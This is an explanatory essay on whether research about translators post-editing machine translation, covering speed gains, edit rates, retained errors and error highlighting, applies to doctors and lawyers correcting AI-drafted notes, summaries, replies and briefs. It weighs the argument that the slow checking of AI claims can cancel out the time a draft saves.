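# Do findings from machine translation post-editing apply to doctors and lawyers editing AI drafts?

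## Post-editing and the review of AI drafts: what is being compared

In post-editing, a human translator corrects a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Translators have worked this way for decades, and researchers have measured how fast they go, how much of the text they change and which mistakes they miss. Doctors and lawyers now have a job that looks much the same. A large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text) drafts a clinical note, an answer to a patient or a legal memo, and the professional corrects and signs it. The translation research is much older, so it is an obvious source for anyone who studies or designs the newer work. How well its findings apply depends on how similar the two jobs are.

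Here, "reviewer" means the translator, doctor or lawyer who corrects the draft and is responsible for the result.

### How a translator post-edits

The translation industry's standard for post-editing, ISO 18587 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017), defines it as editing and correcting machine translation output, and distinguishes two levels. Light post-editing stops once the text is comprehensible. Full post-editing aims at a product comparable to a human translation, and is the relevant level for medicine and law, where the person who signs a document is responsible for all of it. According to the standard, post-editing, unlike ordinary translation, involves three texts: the source text, the machine output and the final text. Doctors and lawyers who correct AI drafts have the last two, but how far they have a source text is a large part of the argument over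 whether post-editing findings apply to them.

Suppose a translator has to turn an English leaflet about a blood thinner into Italian. She opens it in a translation program such as memoQ or Trados Studio, which splits the text into segments, usually one sentence each, and shows them in a table with the English on the left and the machine's Italian on the right. *The Impact of Text Presentation on Translator Performance* (Läubli, Simianer and colleagues, 2020) describes this spreadsheet-like layout as the usual one and notes that the translator generally cannot edit the source side. She reads the first English sentence and the Italian beside it, changes what is wrong and moves down a row. Some software narrows the comparison to a few words. In *IntelliCAT* (2021), an experimental program, selecting words in the machine output highlights the matching source words and shows up to five alternative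 translations.

The translator doesn't have to search for the source text, because each sentence of the draft sits beside the sentence it translates. If the source gives a dose of 5 mg and the draft gives 50 mg, the two figures are on the same row. If the machine has dropped half a sentence, the draft's cell looks suspiciously short. But this layout makes it harder to see the text as a whole. Few rows fit on a screen, and as Läubli and colleagues point out, a pronoun and the noun it refers to can end up in separate boxes.

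Post-editing instructions are usually simple. For *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) told professional translators to edit each machine translation until they considered it publishable. The translators could look up the original article and search the internet for terminology. They could also delete an unusable sentence and translate it from scratch, though the researchers asked them not to do this often.

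ISO has drafted a second edition of the standard, retitled to cover "non-human translation output". Crossley explains in *ISO 18587* that the group revising the standard wanted the broader term to include generative AI and language models as well as dedicated translation systems. The draft still applies only to translation, so it covers a lawyer who corrects a language model's translation of a lease but not one who corrects a lease the model wrote.

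### The drafts that doctors and lawyers correct

In medicine three kinds of AI draft matter most.

- **The visit note.** Software records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into the note that goes into the patient's record: complaint, history, examination, plan.
- **The discharge summary.** When a patient leaves hospital, the model condenses the chart (days or weeks of notes, test results and prescriptions) into a document for the patient's next doctor.
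- **The reply to a patient's message.** Patients write to their clinics through secure online portals, and the model drafts an answer that a clinician can edit, send or throw away. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, trace the live pilots mainly to the message inbox of Epic, a maker of medical-records software, often with OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, behind it. Some versions also supply the model with the doctor's latest assessment and plan for the patient.

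The legal drafts are more varied. In a contract mark-up, the model proposes changes to an agreement, usually one the other side has sent, and the lawyer accepts or rejects each change. A summary of testimony condenses the transcript of a witness's sworn answers, which may run to hundreds of pages. A research memo answers a question of law for a colleague or client and cites the supporting cases and statutes. A court brief argues one side's case to a judge. It combines statements about the facts, statements about the law and advocacy, and the lawyer who signs it is responsible to the court for its contents.

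Translators use "source text" for the text that a translation must match. The term can also cover any record that a draft must match, such as the recording behind a visit note, the chart behind a discharge summary, or the transcript behind a summary of testimony. It is less clear what would count as the source text for a reply or a brief.

### Errors, and the ones that stay in

In an invented example, a patient tells her doctor that she stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets in May, has no chest pain, and is allergic to penicillin. The AI draft of the visit note contains these two sentences: "Patient stopped antihypertensive medication in March. Patient deny chest pain."

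"March" is an accuracy error, a statement that is wrong or unsupported, however well it reads. The sentence is grammatical and medically plausible, so a reader who was not in the room has no reason to doubt it. If the draft had added "lungs clear" when nobody had listened to her chest, that would also be an accuracy error. "Patient deny" is a fluency error, a fault of grammar, wording or style that any competent reader can see in the text and fix without knowing what happened in the visit. The missing allergy is an omission, something the text should contain but does not.

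Now the doctor reads the draft at the end of a long day, changes "deny" to "denies" and signs. The wrong month and the missing allergy are retained errors, meaning errors that remain after review.

Translation researchers draw these lines in slightly different places. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gave the translators who judged quality three main headings for errors: accuracy, which included mistranslations, additions and omissions; linguistic, which included spelling, punctuation and grammar; and style, which included sentences that read badly or too literally. Fluency errors here means the linguistic and style headings combined. Omissions are worth separating from other accuracy errors because a reviewer who might question a wrong month on the page would see nothing to question where an allergy had been left out.

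Counting retained errors is hard because someone has to know what was wrong in the first place. Researchers can have other translators mark the errors that remain in the corrected texts, or they can plant errors themselves so that they know where to look. In *QE4PE*, Sarti and colleagues put 13 critical errors into the machine translations before the post-editors saw them, for example by negating a statement, altering a number or garbling an acronym. Planted errors measure how thoroughly people check, but researchers can learn little from them about how often a machine would make those mistakes on its own.

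### The edit rate

How much a reviewer changes is easier to measure. The edit rate is the number of changes divided by the length of the final text:

$$\text{edit rate} = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions} + \text{shifts}}{\text{words in the final text}}$$

An insertion adds a word, a deletion removes one and a substitution replaces one with another. A shift moves one or more consecutive words to another place in the sentence, and counts as one change no matter how many words move or how far.

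Here is an invented example. A German lease forbids the tenant to sublet the flat after 31 March. The machine's English reads:

> The tenant may after 31 March sublet the whole house

The post-editor corrects it to:

> The tenant may not sublet the flat after 31 March

She has shifted "after 31 March" to the end, inserted "not", deleted "whole" and substituted "flat" for "house". The final sentence has ten words, so these four changes give an edit rate of 4/10, or 40%.

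All four changes count the same, although inserting "not" reverses the meaning of the clause and moving the date only makes it read better. If she had missed the "not", she would have made three changes to reach a sentence of nine words, an edit rate of 33%. The rate would be lower, but the lease would permit what it was meant to forbid. A low edit rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the draft was good or the reviewer was inattentive.

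Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) introduced the measure in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* as an inexpensive way to score translation systems. Their program compares two finished texts and looks for the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. Finding the true minimum is computationally intractable when the changes can include moving words, so the program approximates it. It repeatedly makes whichever move most reduces the number of other changes needed, until no move helps, and then counts the remaining insertions, deletions and substitutions exactly.

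The edits are therefore inferred from the machine's draft and the final text. A translator who rewrites a sentence three times and then restores the machine's version has an edit rate of zero for that sentence, as does one who spends ten minutes confirming that a drug name is right. Researchers and companies often treat the count as a record of what post-editors did, but do Carmo and Kanojia (2024), in *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks*, stress how imperfectly it captures that work. This matters to translators because beliefs about the link between edits and effort influence their rates of pay.

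### Two yardsticks: HTER and TER

An edit rate compares a draft with another text, and the result depends heavily on which text is used. Translation edit rate (TER) compares machine output with a translation that someone wrote independently. Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) compares the output with a version that a person made by correcting it. The 40% figure for the lease is an HTER.

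A sentence from *DivEMT* shows the gap. The English source is "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around." The machine translation describes the waterways as *un buon tema per fondare una vacanza*, roughly "a good theme for founding a holiday". The post-editor changed only the odd verb phrase, to *su cui basare*, "on which to base". That is three changes in a final sentence of 14 words, an HTER of 21%. A different translator, working from the English alone, more freely described the waterways as *un ottimo punto di partenza*, "an excellent starting point", from which to organise a holiday. Measured against that version, the same machine sentence needs eight changes for 16 words, a TER of 50%. (Both counts treat a word with an apostrophe, such as *d'acqua*, as one word.) Much of the higher figure comes from two competent people wording the same sentence differently, not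 from machine errors.

Snover and colleagues designed HTER to exclude that kind of difference. They coached their annotators to change as little as possible while making the text fluent and correct. They also divided the number of edits by the average length of existing reference translations, so that an annotator could not improve the score by padding the corrected text. A translator at work usually has no such references, so the length comes from her corrected text, as in the formula above. Nobody coaches her to change as little as possible either, so her HTER includes changes made for taste as well as corrections of errors.

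Both measures have counterparts for AI drafts. The counterpart of HTER compares a drafted reply with the message the clinician sent, and the counterpart of TER compares it with a reply that another clinician wrote without seeing the draft. According to Guo and colleagues, edit distance and message length are common metrics in studies of AI-drafted replies. Anyone comparing a figure from medicine with one from translation has to check first that both use the same measure.

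The waterways sentence also illustrates priming, in which a reviewer's final text ends up closer to the draft than a text written from scratch would have been. The post-edited Italian keeps the machine's phrase "good theme", which the translator who never saw the machine output did not use. One sentence can't prove priming, since two different people wrote the two versions and might have differed anyway. Priming is harmless where the draft's wording is as good as any other, but it matters when the draft has the wrong emphasis or omits a point that a reviewer writing from scratch would have included.

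### What is in dispute

The jobs differ in three relevant ways. A translator has a complete source text aligned with the draft, while a doctor or lawyer may have a recording, a chart scattered over many screens, or nothing that covers the whole document. A translation has to convey fixed content, but many different texts would be acceptable as a reply to a worried patient or an argument in a case. Translators check one sentence at a time, whereas a discharge summary or brief can go wrong over several pages, in what it includes and how its parts fit together, even if each sentence is sound.

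One view is that the translation findings carry over, because correcting fluent machine-written text is much the same mental work whatever the text is for. A second view is that they do not, because post-editing research describes people comparing two matched texts, and many reviewers of AI drafts have only the draft in front of them. A third view is that the answer depends on the task, specifically on what the reviewer can check the draft against and how much work each check takes.

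## The case that post-editing findings carry over

The strongest argument for applying post-editing findings to medicine and law is that translators, doctors and lawyers edit drafts under the same circumstances. A translator with a leaflet, a doctor with a visit note and a lawyer with a research memo each receive a fluent draft of a text they could have written themselves. Each is short of time and responsible for the result. If these circumstances, rather than anything specific to translation, produce what researchers see in post-editing, the same things should happen in all three jobs.

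There is reason to expect post-editing findings to carry over to doctors and lawyers, because the effects described here do not depend on working with a second language. Correcting a mostly sound draft saves typing, and an editor in a hurry has little reason to reword a sentence that is good enough, so the text should be finished sooner and stay close to the draft. A grammatical error makes the editor stop, but a wrong date in a smooth sentence does not. Professionals also disagree about when a text is good enough to sign, so some will edit far more than others.

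Translators now correct the output of language models too, so their drafts are becoming more like the ones doctors and lawyers edit. For *APEX-VW* (2026), a collection of English healthcare texts with post-edited Spanish translations, one linguist corrected drafts from a dedicated translation system and from OpenAI, in the same editing software and to the same standard of publishable quality. *CHORUS* (2026), a paper on AI tools for professional translators, describes workflows in which a language model translates and the translator keeps oversight of quality and accountability.

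Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the conference interpreter Barry Slaughter Olsen argued in MultiLingual's *What other creative professions can learn from translation* that translators had a head start of six or seven years on other professions, because Google had released its neural translation service in 2016. Neural translation systems use the same general kind of technology as language models. The translators he interviewed reported working faster. Olsen wrote that the awkward grammar of older systems had largely given way to subtler problems, such as mistranslations and missing text. Thomas West, a legal translator, told him it had taken time to get used to the mistakes made by DeepL, a translation service.

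Olsen addressed copywriters, advertisers and journalists. His interviewees discussed translating legal documents but not lawyers correcting AI drafts, so extending the findings to medicine and law depends on how similar the jobs are. Jay Marciano, who works for a translation company, made the most relevant remark. He said that as errors come to involve meaning more than grammar, knowledge of the subject becomes almost more important than language skills. Doctors and lawyers have that knowledge, which suggests they might catch more errors than translators do.

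### Speed

The oldest finding about post-editing is that it saves time. Plitt and Masselot (2010) and Green, Heer and Manning (2013) studied this before neural systems came into use. In *DivEMT*, Sarti and colleagues count both among the early studies that found translators more productive with machine drafts. They add that this early research struggled to reach general conclusions because draft quality, subject matter, languages and translators all varied.

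*DivEMT* was designed to control for some of that. Eighteen professional translators, three for each of six languages, worked through the same short English documents. They translated some from scratch and, for others, post-edited output from Google Translate or mBART-50, an open-source system. The researchers varied the order so that each document went through all three treatments in each language, and measured how many English words the translators processed per minute.

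| Target language | From scratch (words/min) | Google draft (words/min) | Gain | mBART-50 draft (words/min) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 | 84% | 16.3 | 10% |
| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 | 119% | 21.7 | 61% |
| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 | 96% | 15.6 | 95% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 | 34% | 21.0 | 12% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 | 71% | 9.8 | 14% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 | 32% | 11.1 | 23% |

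(All figures are medians. The gains are medians of the individual speed-ups, so they don't follow exactly from the words per minute.)

Post-editing was faster than translating from scratch in every language with both systems, but the gain ranged from 10% to 119%. Sarti and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of English–Czech translation in which the two methods were about equally fast. They did not assess the quality of the finished translations in *DivEMT*, so the table shows how quickly people produced a text they considered publishable, but not whether the post-edited texts were as good.

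Four of the 18 translators rated post-editing as slower than translating from scratch, although they had all worked faster with it. Sarti and colleagues suspect that a few especially bad machine-translated sentences shaped their opinions. When doctors or lawyers estimate in surveys how much time an AI draft saves them, they may also be wrong.

The Google drafts in *DivEMT* date from October 2021, and newer studies of language-model translation offer limited evidence about speed. In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) assumed, from earlier research and internal Google statistics, that post-editing costs 60% as much as translating from scratch. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) timed professionals correcting drafts from a language model, but nobody translated from scratch for comparison. Language models may well save translators more time than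 the systems of 2021 did, since the better system in *DivEMT* led to faster work in all six languages. But Sarti and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that once drafts are good, slight improvements save little further time.

### How close the final text stays to the draft

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest figures on this, including for drafts from a language model. They had professionals correct two German translations of each of 460 English passages, one by GPT-4 and one by a mid-ranked translation system. They then scored the overlap in words and phrases between the drafts and the corrected texts from 0 to 100. The score was 81 for GPT-4 and 70 for the mid-ranked system. For Chinese into English, it was 84 for the top-ranked system and 68 for the mid-ranked one. Corrected texts that came from the same draft also remained more alike than those that came from different drafts.

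Much of this is just competent editing, since a good draft needs few changes. It would be more worrying if a poor draft made the final text worse, and there is some evidence that it does. Expert raters marked the errors in each version and converted them to penalty points, so a lower score is better.

| Text | Penalty before editing | Penalty after editing |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, GPT-4 draft | 3.30 | 2.98 |
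| English–German, mid-ranked draft | 6.45 | 3.83 |
| Chinese–English, top-ranked draft | 2.22 | 1.87 |
| Chinese–English, mid-ranked draft | 3.98 | 2.23 |

Professional editing closed most of the gap between the good and the mediocre drafts, but in both language pairs people who began with the mediocre one still ended with the worse text. This may be because of priming, or because the mediocre drafts contained more errors to begin with, so more got past the editors.

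Priming may also affect style. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Toral, who found that post-edited texts use simpler and more standardised language than translations from scratch.

### Which errors survive

The *QE4PE* drafts contained 13 planted errors. Sarti and colleagues had six professionals, three working into Italian and three into Dutch, correct the drafts without help from the software. On average, the professionals fixed 44% of the planted errors.

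One of the planted errors, in a medical abstract, changed a finding of no significant differences in the patients' principal diagnoses to a finding of significant differences. The six translators had the English on the screen next to the translation throughout, and three of them corrected this error. Only one corrected a passage in which two numbers had been swapped. All six left one of the garbled acronyms uncorrected, but they all removed a planted addition.

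Translators still miss critical errors when they edit drafts by language models. Van Tellingen and colleagues planted 16 such errors, including reversed negations and serious omissions, in Dutch translations by a language model. Professionals who edited without help fixed 62.5% of them. That is a higher figure than in *QE4PE*, but the texts and errors were different, so it doesn't mean that translators have become more careful.

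Van Tellingen and colleagues set no time limit and told the translators to take breaks, so deadline pressure does not explain why they missed errors. If anything, a doctor editing between appointments would miss more.

Planted errors are mostly accuracy errors, so comparing how often accuracy and fluency errors survive editing requires other data from *QE4PE*. Translators marked the errors in 148 segments, in both the machine drafts and the edited versions. The table sums their counts for Italian and Dutch, using only the editors who worked without help. The counts after editing are averages over the three editors in each language.

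| Error | In the draft | After editing | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accuracy | 58 | 32 | 55% |
| Major fluency | 36 | 11 | 31% |
| Minor accuracy | 71 | 48 | 68% |
| Minor fluency | 119 | 108 | 91% |

Among major errors the pattern is the expected one. More than half the accuracy errors remained, against less than a third of the fluency errors. Most of that difference comes from Italian, though, because the Dutch drafts contained only seven major fluency errors. Among minor errors the pattern is reversed. Editors left nearly all the minor fluency errors, and in Italian the number of minor complaints about readability actually rose from 25 to 30. One plausible reason is that minor faults of style are partly a matter of taste, so an editor may see nothing wrong with a sentence that the next reader finds clumsy. (These are net counts. An editor who fixes one error and introduces another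 leaves the total unchanged.)

The results for GPT-4 in Liu and colleagues' study fit the claim about serious errors better. About half of the major errors in its German drafts were accuracy errors and only 12% were fluency errors, while fluency errors made up about half of the minor ones. Human editing raised the share of error-free passages from 33.5% to 45.7%, largely by fixing minor errors, since the number of major errors fell by only 4.3%.

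The safest conclusion is that *serious* accuracy errors often remain after post-editing, probably more often than serious fluency errors. These data don't support the broader claim that accuracy errors of every kind remain more often.

### How much editors differ

*QE4PE* shows that professionals editing identical drafts without assistance can change very different amounts of text. On social media posts, three Dutch translators changed 7%, 18% and 32% of the text. On medical abstracts, the figures were 2%, 10% and 19%. Sarti and colleagues also found that a translator's identity helped to predict whether she would leave a sentence unedited.

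Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast translators worked and how much they improved the drafts, so the fast editors were not obviously careless. The study gives hospitals and law firms no support for treating quick review as a sign of negligence.

Large individual differences also appear with language-model drafts. Van Tellingen and colleagues offered translators suggested corrections, and individual translators accepted between 27% and 77% of them. The researchers also found strong individual differences in speed and note that Terribile (2024) had reported the same.

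Some of the variation may come from what people know about the subject. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who corrected French machine translations of English research abstracts about language technology. One group was made up of 16 researchers in that field. The other had four people, whom the authors call translators, although the group also included linguists, students and professors of translation. Annotators examined the 24 abstracts that both groups had corrected. The researchers left 68 machine errors uncorrected, and the translators left 131. The researchers introduced slightly more errors into text that had been correct (33 against 26), but their final versions contained fewer errors overall (131 against 190).

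This is what we would expect from Marciano's remark. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study had only four translators and the researchers had a large advantage. The organisers encouraged them to edit translations of their own papers, so they knew what each abstract was supposed to say. A doctor correcting the note of a visit she conducted has a similar advantage. The translation findings might therefore carry over in direction, but with lower error rates.

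### Highlighting suspected errors

If reviewers miss errors because nothing on the page draws attention to them, software that marks suspicious words might help. Researchers have tried this for years. According to van Tellingen and colleagues, earlier trials found limited or no productivity gains, and one group concluded in 2021 that the detectors of the time were not yet accurate enough to help.

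*QE4PE* is the larger of the two recent trials. It involved 42 professionals, but only 24 of them edited in the main comparison. The others prepared the highlights or judged the results. Six editors worked without highlights, and three groups of six each saw a different type:

- words that other professionals had changed when they edited the same drafts earlier;
- words that a program trained on human error markings had flagged;
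- words for which the translation model's own probabilities were unstable, a sign that it might have gone wrong.

No type of highlight made editors consistently faster. When Sarti and colleagues compared the same people working with and without highlights, two-thirds were slower with them on medical abstracts, some taking up to twice as long, while two-thirds were faster on social media posts. The researchers suspect that editors stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post. Italian translators who saw highlights changed more than twice as much text as those who did not, while Dutch translators who saw them changed about a third less.

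Average quality scores hardly differed, but editors with highlights fixed 60% to 63% of the planted errors, compared with 44% for editors without them. Better detection alone did not lead to more fixes. The highlights based on the model's probabilities covered every planted error, and those from the trained program covered only 62%, yet editors in both groups fixed 60%.

It is also unclear that the extra care extended to errors nobody had planted. The annotators' counts of all major errors left in the final texts show no consistent benefit:

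| Highlights | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 24 |
| Other professionals' edits | 6 | 32 |
| Trained program | 28 | 30 |
| Model's own probabilities | 42 | 18 |

In four of six comparisons, more major errors remained with highlights than without. Each figure is an average over only three people, so individual differences could easily produce this pattern. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about the planted-error results.

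van Tellingen and colleagues ran the more recent trial, with drafts from a language model. Eight professionals edited English–Dutch translations of news and medical texts in four ways: without help, with either of two types of highlight, and with highlights plus suggested corrections. Everyone worked in all four ways, so differences between individuals matter less than in *QE4PE*. Neither speed nor quality improved significantly. But a trial with eight people could miss a modest gain, and a single assessor judged quality.

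The results for planted errors were again different. Editors fixed 62.5% of them without help, 91% with either type of highlight and 84% with suggestions. (The counts printed beside these percentages don't match them, but the percentages fit the design, which gave editors 32 chances to catch a planted error in each condition.) The highlights had an unfair advantage, though, because the two detection programs found only 11 and 10 of the 16 planted errors and the researchers marked the rest by hand. They did this to test whether a highlight helps when it is there, but a hospital or law firm would have nobody to add the missing ones.

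Five of the eight translators said the highlights had not helped them notice errors, although the results suggest they had. Six people thought the suggested corrections had made them faster, but the measurements showed no average gain in speed.

"Highlighting helps little" is thus a fair summary for speed and average quality, but not for critical errors, which matter most to someone who signs a medical or legal document.

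### Better drafts

Editors change good drafts less. In Liu and colleagues' English–German data, they altered 68% of the passages from GPT-4 and 87% of those from the mid-ranked system. Editing reduced the number of major errors by 4.3% in GPT-4's drafts, compared with 41.3% in the mid-ranked system's. GPT-4's edited texts still had fewer major errors (roughly 200 against 275), because its drafts had fewer than half as many before editing (211 against 470).

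A natural interpretation is that people trust a good draft and read it less carefully. The errors themselves could also be different. A weak system makes blunders that anyone would catch, while the errors that a strong system still makes may be ones that an equally careful reader would miss. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same errors into good and bad drafts. Under either explanation, a better drafting model improves the final text, but the reviewer contributes less to its safety.

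### What the edit rate and a second reader can measure

If people edit better drafts less, the edit rate seems to be a convenient measure of draft quality. It worked in Minder and colleagues' comparison of DeepL with two other translation systems, Systran and eTranslation, where it ranked all three in the same order as the human annotators did.

| Editors | DeepL | Systran | eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
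| Researchers in the field | 13.8% | 19.7% | 24.4% |
| Translators | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.6% |

Both rows rank the systems in the same order, but the edit rates are not comparable between rows. The researchers changed the best system's drafts more than the translators changed the worst system's, although most of these rates come from different abstracts, which may account for part of the gap. A team that edits 11% of its drafts can therefore have worse software than a team that edits 14%, if its editors are less demanding.

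DeepL's drafts had the highest quality scores, but after editing, the texts based on Systran's drafts scored 89.7 out of 100, compared with 84.5 for those based on DeepL's.

Automatic quality scores, which like TER rely on an existing human translation, are an even weaker guide to how much work a draft will need. In *DivEMT*, Google's Vietnamese translations scored 45.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping phrases, and its Dutch translations scored 29.1. Yet Dutch translators more than doubled their speed with Google's drafts, while Vietnamese translators gained 32%. Dutch translators also accepted about a quarter of Google's sentences unchanged, against about 3% for Vietnamese. Sarti and colleagues warn that such scores are hardly comparable between languages, and within each language the higher-scoring system did save more time. But nobody could have used the scores to predict which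 language's translators would benefit most. A drafting model's score on a medical or legal benchmark may be just as poor a guide to how long a doctor or lawyer will spend correcting its drafts.

Neither measure shows which errors the editor missed, so researchers rely on second readers to find them. The industry also uses second readers; in *APEX-VW*, a proofreader checked the linguists' work.

How well a count of retained errors works depends on whether different readers would mark the same errors. The closest evidence is about edits rather than errors. Before the main part of *QE4PE*, three professionals in each language edited the same drafts separately, and Sarti and colleagues measured how well each person's changes matched the words that most of the three had changed. The average was about 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. Second readers would probably agree about a reversed negation,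 but they may well disagree about many smaller faults, and the count would then depend on who did it.

### Eight predictions for medicine and law

If post-editing findings carry over, the predictions below should hold for doctors and lawyers who correct AI drafts. Each prediction comes with a judgement of how firmly research supports it for translators.

1. **Editing a good draft is faster than writing.** Firm on the direction, though the size of the gain varies enormously and the best measurements predate language-model drafts.
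2. **The final text stays close to the draft.** Firm. It is less clear how much of this is priming and how much is sensible restraint.
3. **Fluent accuracy errors survive more often than fluency errors.** Not firm. The evidence favours it for major errors and contradicts it for minor ones.
4. **Reviewers differ widely in how much they edit.** Firm.
5. **Highlighting suspected errors helps little.** Fairly firm for speed and average quality. For planted critical errors, both recent trials point the other way.
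6. **Better drafts are edited less, and their rare errors are missed more.** Firm on the editing. The claim about missed errors rests mainly on one study, which did not track individual errors.
7. **The edit rate measures draft quality.** Firm only as a way of ranking systems when the same kind of reviewer edits similar texts. It fails when the reviewers differ.
8. **A second reader can count retained errors.** Not firm. Translation researchers depend on this method, but the studies described here use it without testing how far it can be trusted.

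## The case that they do not carry over, and the view that it depends on the task

The case against applying post-editing findings to doctors and lawyers starts with the fact that a translator has the source text beside the draft. She can use it to check the draft quickly, check all of it, and reach a definite answer about whether it is correct. For many clinical and legal drafts, at least one of these is not possible, and for some, none are.

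Some checks take a few seconds, like comparing two doses on the same row, but a doctor correcting a discharge summary may have to search several parts of the chart to confirm the date of one test.

Post-editors can check a translation fully against the source text, because the source covers everything the translation should contain. But a recording of a visit doesn't include what the doctor saw when she silently examined a rash, and no document lists every argument a brief should make.

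A check is decidable if it has an answer that competent people would accept. Nobody disputes that 50 mg is a mistranslation of 5 mg, but two good lawyers can disagree about whether a precedent supports an argument. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes software to verify legal reasoning, says that mathematicians can prove or disprove most of the statements they work on, whereas legal questions often have several defensible answers. Checks within one document can also differ in how decidable they are. The software tested in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) had the most trouble detecting citation errors that misrepresented the content of the cited case.

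According to this argument, editing saves translators time because they can check a sentence much faster than they can write one. A reviewer whose checks are slow must either check everything and lose the time the draft saved her, or skip some checks and sign statements she hasn't confirmed.

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that lawyers' duties to the court require them to verify AI output by hand, and that this work often cancels most of the benefit of using AI. He offers no measurements, and in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) he calls the claim a hypothesis.

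### What checking costs

A simple formula makes the argument more precise. Editing a draft is faster than writing the text from scratch when

$$\text{reading time} + (\text{checks} \times \text{time per check}) + \text{fixing time} < \text{writing time}$$

In an invented example, a doctor needs 15 minutes to write a document herself. The AI draft takes 1.5 minutes to read and contains 12 factual claims. Two of them are wrong, and each error takes a minute to fix.

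If each check takes 15 seconds, she spends 3 minutes on checks and the full review takes 6.5 minutes, less than half the time she would need to write the document. If each check takes 2 minutes, she spends 24 minutes on checks and the full review takes 27.5 minutes. Reviewing takes as long as writing when each check takes just under a minute.

Now suppose that each check takes 2 minutes and that she has to finish within 15 minutes for the draft to be of any use to her. She has time to check six of the 12 claims. If she has no idea where the two errors are, she will catch one of them on average and finish in 14.5 minutes. In about 23% of such drafts, she will catch neither.

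This result would look fine to a hospital that measured only time and edits. The doctor took half a minute less than she would have taken to write the text herself, and her edit rate was lower than that of a careful colleague who found both errors.

The formula also shows why a better draft may not save much time. A draft with no errors would save her the 2 minutes of fixing, but with slow checks the full review would still take 25.5 minutes, because she can't know the draft is correct until she has checked it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only an estimated 8.3% of the AI-drafted reports they reviewed, yet did not report significant time savings. The paper's explanation is that they were still responsible for verifying everything.

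*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar reasoning to GDPval, a collection of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models. On one subset, experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished piece of work. Even if a model produced its drafts instantly and nobody had to fix anything, the work could go at most 3.7 times as fast. (The review time comes from people who were grading the work, and someone who had to sign it might take longer.)

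Evaluating a draft takes time even when there are few facts to verify. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing short essays with an AI assistant, participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but saved only about 7.5% to 10% of their time. They spent much of the remaining time considering its suggestions. But they received the suggestions while writing, and someone editing a finished draft may work differently.

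A reviewer with time for only six checks would do better if she knew which claims were most likely to be wrong, but lawyers usually don't know this. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a lawyer has to divide her time between checking quotations, authorities and analysis without evidence about where her particular tool tends to fail.

The formula makes some important simplifications. It treats every check as separate, although one look at a medication list might be enough to check five claims, and it assumes every check gives the right answer. It also doesn't account for omissions. A translator comes across them while comparing sentences, but a doctor may have to read the whole chart to find what a discharge summary has left out.

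### Writing from scratch needs look-ups too

The obvious reply is that people also look things up when they write, so a comparison between editing a draft and writing one should count look-ups in both. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, says lawyers should weigh the resources they need to verify a draft against those they would need to write it in the traditional way.

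*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, argues against Yuvaraj that lawyers already verify memos by junior colleagues and reports by experts. It says Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways. It also claims that many litigators cite cases they haven't read. If so, the usual comparison is unfair to AI drafts, because it compares a fully checked draft with a text that nobody fully checked.

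How much this reply helps depends on what the writing time includes. Suppose the 15 minutes in the example covers only thinking and typing, and the doctor would also have to look up all 12 facts at 2 minutes each. Writing then takes 39 minutes, while editing takes 27.5.

But a doctor who finishes in 15 minutes can't be looking up 12 facts at 2 minutes each. She must already know most of them, so she can check most of the draft from memory in a few seconds per claim. The slow checks are on claims she wouldn't have known or wouldn't have made. She can leave out points she can't support when she writes the document herself, but when she edits, she has to deal with whatever is in the draft.

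Invented court cases are the extreme example. A reader who commented on the Slaw article pointed out that a lawyer can spend a long time searching for a case that doesn't exist, a problem that cases from textbooks and citation indexes don't present. Neither the article nor the comment gives any timings, so the dispute about legal research remains open. Still, the reply refutes the claim that verification always cancels the gain, but not the narrower one that editing is a poor choice when the draft contains many statements that the reviewer could not have written from her own knowledge and cannot quickly look up.

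### A direct test with summaries

Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) tested post-editing on summaries in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*. They hired 72 freelancers with experience in writing, journalism or communication. Half summarised news articles and half summarised stories posted on Reddit. Within each half, 12 people wrote their summaries from scratch, 12 edited drafts by Pegasus, a summarisation program, and 12 edited drafts written by humans. Each person did ten summaries, and the researchers didn't tell the editors where the drafts came from. Other people then rated the results from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

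Editing improved the draft summaries of Reddit posts, but the summaries that people wrote from scratch were still significantly better than the edited ones, whether a machine or a human had written the draft.

On news articles, Lai and colleagues found no significant difference in overall quality between summaries written from scratch and edited machine drafts. With only 12 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the methods were equally good. The summaries written from scratch scored significantly higher for coverage, which suggests that editors failed to add some of what was missing from the machine drafts. Editing appeared to be faster than writing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

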